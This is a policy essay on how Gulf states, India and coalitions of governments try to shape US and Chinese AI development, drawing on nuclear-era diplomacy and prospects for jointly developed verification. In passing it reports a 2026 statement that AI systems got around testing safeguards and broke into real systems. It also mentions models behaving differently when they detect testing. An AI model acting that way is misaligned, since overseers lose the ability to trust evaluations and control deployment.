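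The Gulf states probably did influence American policy. Supporters of chip exports to the Gulf, including Trump's AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, argued that Gulf countries would buy from Huawei if the United States refused to sell. Huawei made few AI chips and had plenty of customers in China, which weakened this threat. Gulf money may have mattered more. Trump also disliked Biden's export rule for other reasons and might have scrapped it anyway, so the Gulf's influence is hard to measure. It won the Gulf states more access to American chips but had no visible effect on how developers design or train their models.

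Gulf states may also gain influence through investment. State-backed Gulf investors own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned his staff that the prospect of further Gulf investment could give these investors some soft power over the company. This is plausible because a developer that expects to raise more money has a reason to avoid offending its backers. But no public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has used its stake to change a model.

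The war with Iran showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services in the region. Gulf states continued to cooperate with Washington afterwards. Humain launched its platform six months later, and Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, as Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports. But the attacks may have delayed construction, and they give American companies more reason to use Gulf sites for serving customers and to train their most important models elsewhere. If the companies moved much of their training to the Gulf, Iran could slow American AI development by attacking data centres there, without any bargaining.

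### India's market

India has well over a billion people, many of whom already use American AI. Washington left India out of the first Pax Silica signing but brought it in two months later, in February 2026. At the signing in New Delhi, Helberg spoke mainly about resisting "economic coercion and blackmail", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

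India's largest visible gains came before it joined. In late 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, while Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India and Amazon $35 billion across all its Indian businesses by 2030. These companies wanted Indian customers and engineers whether or not the government signed a declaration. India might still use its membership to get better access to restricted models.

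India has also had a small effect on what developers build. OpenAI introduced a cheaper version of ChatGPT in India before other countries, and in November 2025 it published a test of how well models handle 12 Indian languages and questions about Indian culture. The test gives developers a reason to improve their models for Indian users. This changes the direction of AI in the broad sense of what it is useful for, but it has no obvious effect on safeguards, and the change came more from Indian customers than from the Indian government.

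India could probably ask for more, given how much the coalition that Amadori and colleagues propose would need it. It has instead used its position to attract investment. A threat to turn to China would be hard to believe, because the two countries dispute their border and India has banned many Chinese apps since 2020. A threat to run Chinese open-weight models on Indian servers would be more credible, because India could do this without Beijing's agreement.

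### Whether foreign sites and money speed up the race

A data centre abroad gives American developers more usable compute only if some of their chips would otherwise sit idle. Suppose they have enough chips to use 10 gigawatts, but American sites can supply only 8. A one-gigawatt campus abroad would then raise the compute in use by an eighth, which is about a month and a half of growth if compute normally doubles every nine months. If compute accounts for half of progress, as Cotra assumes, developers would reach any given level of ability about three weeks sooner.

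A second foreign gigawatt would bring the total gain to about six weeks. A third would add nothing, because no chips would be left for it. If American sites could have supplied all 10 gigawatts, even the first foreign campus would only have moved chips abroad. Foreign capacity would also have to keep growing as fast as American capacity to preserve the lead of a few weeks.

It makes little difference whether developers train models at the foreign site, because serving customers from there can free chips at home for research.

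Sites and power may be scarce. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity limits, and developers also face local opposition. Maxwell reports that San Francisco and Oakland paused new data centres in October 2026. Those cities host few of the giant sites that frontier training needs, but similar opposition elsewhere would make foreign hosts more valuable. Foreign sites therefore probably speed up American AI development slightly.

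The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with equally large ones in the United States could double this effect, but only if Emirati money paid for American sites that nobody else would have built, and if there were enough chips and power for them. The UAE also pledged in 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI. The full amount looks unlikely, because it would take $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual output.

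Gulf capital matters most to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which lack the profits that Google and Microsoft earn from older businesses. It has little effect on the pace of AI development if other investors would have provided the same money on slightly worse terms. But if other investors became nervous about AI, a few large state funds could keep a developer spending when it would otherwise have to slow down.

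Courted states can also slow Chinese developers by helping to enforce American export controls. According to Bureaucracy Times, Washington has offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo records and flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence by mid-November that the system was running. Since China may depend heavily on smuggled chips, good enforcement in transit countries could slow its developers significantly. But Panama would be helping to carry out an American policy, so most of the influence would still be Washington's.

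### The price of loyalty

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argues that the rivalry gives power to "swing countries". Beijing lacks Washington's network of allies, so it has to attract partners, and Washington has to offer those countries enough to keep them away from Beijing. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined WAICO and openly wants to work with both sides. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, told the Associated Press that it was considering joining WAICO.

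Other experts quoted in the same report think states won't be able to choose freely for much longer. The State Department's October warning supports their view, as does the draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" that Reuters described in August. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht explained when a country can avoid choosing. A country with money or a useful industry can deal with both superpowers if they treat AI mainly as something to sell. But if both restrict access to their best models for security reasons, it has to pick one and prove that it can guard the technology.

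Leicht thinks the hardest case is a mixture of the two, in which the United States restricts its best models while China freely sells cheaper ones. A country that chooses the cheaper models may discover too late that it needed the restricted ones. Much of this had happened by the end of 2026, although the United States still let Nvidia sell chips to countries that also used Chinese AI.

Both arguments can be right at different times, because competition raises the price of a country's loyalty before it commits itself, and the commitment lowers that price afterwards. Suppose a host's exclusive loyalty is worth $8 billion to Washington and $5 billion to Beijing. If both bid, Washington has to offer slightly more than $5 billion. The host then builds its data centres around American chips and software, and would lose $4 billion by abandoning them. When the deal comes up for renewal, a $5 billion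 offer from Beijing is worth only $1 billion to the host, so Washington can keep the host's loyalty for slightly more than $1 billion.

Competition among hosts also keeps down the price each can charge. If Paraguay can supply similar power and minerals for $2 billion, Washington has little reason to pay Kazakhstan $5 billion. Each new member of Pax Silica makes the others easier to replace, unless the new member supplies something rare.

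A host can therefore best ask for influence before the chips arrive. It could, for example, insist that its own experts test a model before a developer runs it in the new data centre. The developer might agree if the tests were less of a burden than waiting for a site elsewhere. None of the courted governments is known to have asked for this.

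## Whether outside diplomacy moves Washington and Beijing

The states that both superpowers court have mostly asked for chips and investment for themselves. A group of governments could ask for something broader, such as safety rules for every frontier developer, without any of them facing American or Chinese anger alone. Governments tried such joint diplomacy three times in 2026.

| | G7 summit, June | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Paris Call, November |
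|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | The seven members, with the EU taking part | 20 at first and 21 a day later, plus the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Main content | A promise of closer cooperation, and talks about access for "trusted partners" | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps an international body | Common methods of evaluation, independent testing and published findings |
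| United States | Took part | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China | Not a member | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Frontier developers | Executives attended a lunch | No companies among the signatories | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta did not |

### What the governments asked for

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, days after Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. They issued a joint statement promising to work together on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but the G7 has no formal powers, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The more practical idea was to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Diplomats had not settled who these partners would be. One said they could be countries or companies, The Jerusalem Post reported in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant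 access to US AI models*. If companies qualify, Washington could let a German bank use a model without giving the German government any say.

As far as is publicly known, the G7 has not since agreed on a scheme. The phrase "trusted partners" also suits Washington, which had already used it in the Pax Silica declaration when promising access. In October the State Department used the same phrase to warn countries away from Chinese initiatives. A scheme based on trust could therefore give the United States more influence over its allies.

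At the summit in France, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing, as Constantin reports. The executives were partly using the summit to lobby Washington.

The September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), went further. Its signatories said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states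 when AI crossed agreed levels of capability.

The signatories did not say who would make testing mandatory. They set no deadline, threatened no penalty and did not ask anyone to slow down, although they cited warnings that AI was developing too fast to manage. Britain, France, Japan and India stayed out along with the United States and China, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the countries that supply the most important parts of the AI chip chain, only the Netherlands was on the first list of signatories. That week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both superpowers.

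Seven weeks later, the Paris Call cited the September statement by name. Of the six governments that signed the Paris Call, all but France had also signed the September statement. Far fewer governments signed than in September, but this time ten companies and four civil society organisations joined them, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies did not include any Chinese developers.

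The Paris signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and to publish all but the sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluators checking. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Scott adds that it is unclear how anyone would enforce this.

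Taken literally, the promise to follow standards throughout a model's life would cover unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But an American developer could argue that its competent national authority is in Washington, which has set few binding standards. The governments also published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. An agreement between rivals would depend more on verification than on anything else on that list.

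The Paris Call probably changed little for the American companies that signed, at least at first. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already accepted many similar duties in the EU's Code of Practice. No test, delayed release or shutdown is publicly known to have followed from the Paris promises, though a month is a short time to judge. Three of the six governments, Finland, France and the Netherlands, want to compete in the race as well as gain more control over it, and on 2 December they helped launch a European AI laboratory.

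### Cause or sequence

Washington and Beijing reached their own agreements on AI soon after the September and November statements, and some of the wording is similar.

| Subject | What other governments asked for or promised | What Washington and Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents (September) | Agreed on a channel between the two of them (26 September) |
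| Testing | Mandatory tests (September), a common framework (Paris) | Announced no requirement, though an American official expected them to share methods |
| Human control | AI "under human direction, oversight and control" (September) | Xi called for human control, and an American official reported a pledge on military AI (November) |
| Institutions | Perhaps a UN body with a role in verification (September) | Set up a dialogue between the two of them |

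The incident channel is the most likely case of outside influence. Finland published the September statement on the 21st, the UN Security Council discussed AI on the 23rd, and Trump received Xi on the 24th. Two days later, both governments announced the channel.

But the two governments had decided in May to hold talks on AI, and their delegations had met before Xi reached Washington. According to CBS News, they announced the channel together with faster work on military crisis communications, which suggests that the channel came out of their own efforts to prevent a clash. It also does much less than the September signatories wanted, since other countries would not receive the reports and companies are not required to make them.

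The statement and the channel may also have had a common cause. The July incidents involving OpenAI's models and the UK institute's tests gave every government a reason to want warnings, whether or not other governments asked for them.

The timing is weak evidence of outside influence because a channel was already likely. For illustration, an observer might see a 20 per cent chance that outside pressure was affecting the two governments, and put the chance of a channel by late September at 60 per cent with such pressure and 50 per cent without it. The channel's appearance would then raise the estimate of outside influence only to 23 per cent. If Trump had accepted mandatory testing instead, the evidence would be far stronger. Assuming a 30 per cent chance of that with outside pressure and 5 per cent without it, the estimate would rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

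During Xi's visit, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The new dialogue is meant only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House document quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

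Xi's remarks on human control resemble the September statement more closely, but China had been using nearly the same phrase since 2023, so if anyone borrowed the wording, it was more likely the signatories.

The case for influence in November is weaker still. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days after the Paris Call, and Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" without defining them. The reported pledge to involve humans in military decisions does not match any of the Paris commitments on evaluation and safety standards. Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons two years earlier. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

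So far the evidence shows only that the statements came before the two governments acted. Evidence that they influenced either government could be an official who credited them, a clause that negotiators took from them, or a concession that either government had previously refused, but none of these is public. Private diplomacy may have had more effect than the record shows, but that would not explain why it produced only what the two governments were already discussing.

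### The UN bodies and the AI summits

The United Nations has created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a regular dialogue on governing AI that is open to all member states. The General Assembly approved the panel's appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to AI developers, and neither is known to have changed what American or Chinese developers do. The panel could still help if it gave governments a shared account of AI's risks written by neither superpower.

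The international AI summits have a better record, mainly because of one meeting. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, co-hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had one. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not, and all four published a framework or a draft in the first half of February 2025. The deadline very probably explains why they acted within days of one another.

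The Seoul commitment is the clearest case of joint diplomacy changing the conduct of frontier developers, but the change was modest. The companies wrote their own rules and can rewrite them, and Zhu's study of such frameworks found that most later changes weakened them. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that signed in Seoul, is not known to have met the deadline. The commitment also suited the Biden administration, so American companies did not have to choose between a foreign request and their own government. It worked because it named particular companies, asked each for a document whose existence outsiders could check, and set a deadline, none of which the September 2026 statement did.

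### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear diplomacy offers more hope, because countries without nuclear weapons helped bring about treaties that the superpowers signed. In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a UN General Assembly resolution recognising the danger of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. 37 countries voted for its central paragraph and none against, but 44 abstained, including the United States. Aiken withdrew the resolution and submitted a new version the next year.

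Aiken's main problem was that the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and wanted to continue. The 1959 text allowed this as long as the Americans kept control of the weapons. Washington voted for it and Moscow abstained. The 1960 text was stricter, and this time Moscow voted for it and Washington abstained. In 1961 Aiken found wording that both could accept. Nuclear powers would not hand control of their weapons to other states or help them make their own, and other states would not make or acquire any. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously.

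The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the same bargain in its first two articles, so Ireland had already supplied a draft, and four years of debate had shown what each superpower objected to. But the treaty took almost seven more years. Washington was considering a shared nuclear force with its European allies, and Moscow refused to sign anything that might give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed on a text only after the Americans dropped that plan.

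By then both superpowers badly wanted a treaty, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and neither wanted more nuclear states. The treaty therefore required very little of them. Countries without the bomb negotiated a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but the promise had no deadline. Ireland helped to limit which countries had nuclear weapons, but the arms race between the superpowers continued, and their combined stockpile grew by more than half before it peaked in 1986.

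### The 1963 test ban

Outsiders pressed the superpowers more directly over nuclear tests. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over islanders and a Japanese fishing boat. The next month, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Public fear of fallout grew over the following years, including in the United States.

The harder problem was how to detect cheating. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on their instruments. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. In April 1962 eight non-aligned countries at the disarmament talks in Geneva, including India, Mexico and Sweden, proposed a compromise. Existing national stations would send their measurements to an international commission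 of scientists, and a country suspected of a test could invite the commission to inspect the site.

Both superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for discussion, but they disagreed about whether a country could refuse an inspection. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. They avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which American, British and Soviet negotiators finished in Moscow in July 1963 without the non-aligned countries taking part.

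The non-aligned states had kept pressing for a nuclear test ban and had offered a serious technical proposal, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not use it. The superpowers had their own reasons to agree, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both and a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb. The United States and Britain had also already proposed a partial ban in August 1962. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers kept testing underground and improving their weapons, so it affected how they conducted the arms race much more than its pace.

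Some of the technical work proved useful much later. In the 1960s Sweden proposed that countries share earthquake measurements to detect underground nuclear tests, and from 1976 an international group of scientists developed the idea. Their work became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force.

### Where AI differs

Aiken asked the superpowers to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. The governments that signed the September statement want rules for the leading AI powers themselves, which is much harder to ask for. The closest equivalent to the Irish proposal would be a ban on spreading the most dangerous models. Washington might like that, but China uses open-weight models to win influence, and many middle powers rely on those models as a fallback. Such a ban could leave these middle powers more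 dependent on the United States.

Verification is also harder for AI training than it was for nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Anyone with the right instruments could detect those tests from abroad, which made the 1963 treaty possible. Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, so training has no obvious counterpart to that easy partial agreement. Governments could start by restricting something visible, such as the release of models, but developers would then keep improving unreleased ones, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

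Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the nuclear arsenals. This could help outside governments, which can get promises from companies without waiting for Washington, as South Korea and Britain did in Seoul. It also weakens those promises, because a company that keeps one may lose customers to a rival that does not.

The greatest difference from the nuclear case may be the time available. Nearly ten years passed between Aiken's first resolution and the treaty, and more than nine between Nehru's appeal and the partial test ban. At the pace of Aiken's effort, the September statement would lead to a treaty in mid-2036. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, diplomacy would have to move far faster than it did for nuclear weapons, but patient work on drafts and verification could matter a great deal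 if AI takes a decade longer.

### Research that rivals could share

Rivals can work together on safety before they agree to any limit. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Washington gained because a Soviet accident could have started a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give this example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and look for similar opportunities in AI.

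Cooperation on safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. Much safety research carries at least one of these risks. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved but also more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon involve secret knowledge about those weapons. If two countries build software together, one could hide a way into the other's systems.

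Bucknall and colleagues find that verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. Verification methods check what a developer has done, ideally without seeing its model, and shared protocols are agreed procedures for safety work. Washington and Beijing would both have to trust a verification method before relying on it, so they have good reason to design it together. Scientists could do much of this work before their governments wanted a treaty, which would save time if the governments later decided to seek one.

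American and Chinese scientists already cooperate a good deal. Measured by co-written papers, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues found much less cooperation between the two governments. The test methods that Bessent expects the governments to exchange could fit either the safer or the riskier kind of research. A procedure for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested would probably be safe to share, but a detailed test of its knowledge of nerve agents would not.

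A middle power can contribute to this research without either superpower's permission. Britain's institute has the experience to help with testing methods, and the common framework in the Paris Call could produce procedures that China later adopts. Such contributions would affect the direction of AI, and could also affect its pace if reliable verification eventually made a mutual slowdown possible.

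### Third countries as hosts

Third countries have been useful places for American and Chinese officials to meet. Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite criticism at home, and both superpowers signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi made their pledge on nuclear weapons that November in Peru, during a summit of Pacific countries.

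The hosts' influence on the results is harder to find. Switzerland provided a room in Geneva, but the talks produced no public agreement. Peru happened to be hosting a summit that both presidents attended. Britain has the best claim to influence, because it chose the subject, drafted much of the declaration and brought in China, which some of its allies would have left out, but the declaration committed nobody to a particular safeguard. In 2026 Trump and Xi held all three of their meetings in their own countries.

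Hosts may matter more for scientists, who find it harder to meet when relations are bad. Chinese and Western AI researchers have met in England and Venice, among other places, and jointly called for limits on dangerous AI. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries, who helped write a list of priorities for safety research. These meetings give officials proposals to draw on later. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a private conference in London suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to get round the dispute over inspectors in talks on a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet government soon offered to accept three of them. The offer did not save the complete ban, but it shows how quickly an idea from such a meeting could reach a government.

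A neutral country could also host tests of verification methods. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists needed no third country because they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Frontier AI developers would be much more reluctant to let a rival's scientists into a working data centre. Singapore or Switzerland could set aside a small cluster of chips on which each side tried to cheat and to catch the other cheating. The tests would not require a frontier model or access to either superpower's data centres.
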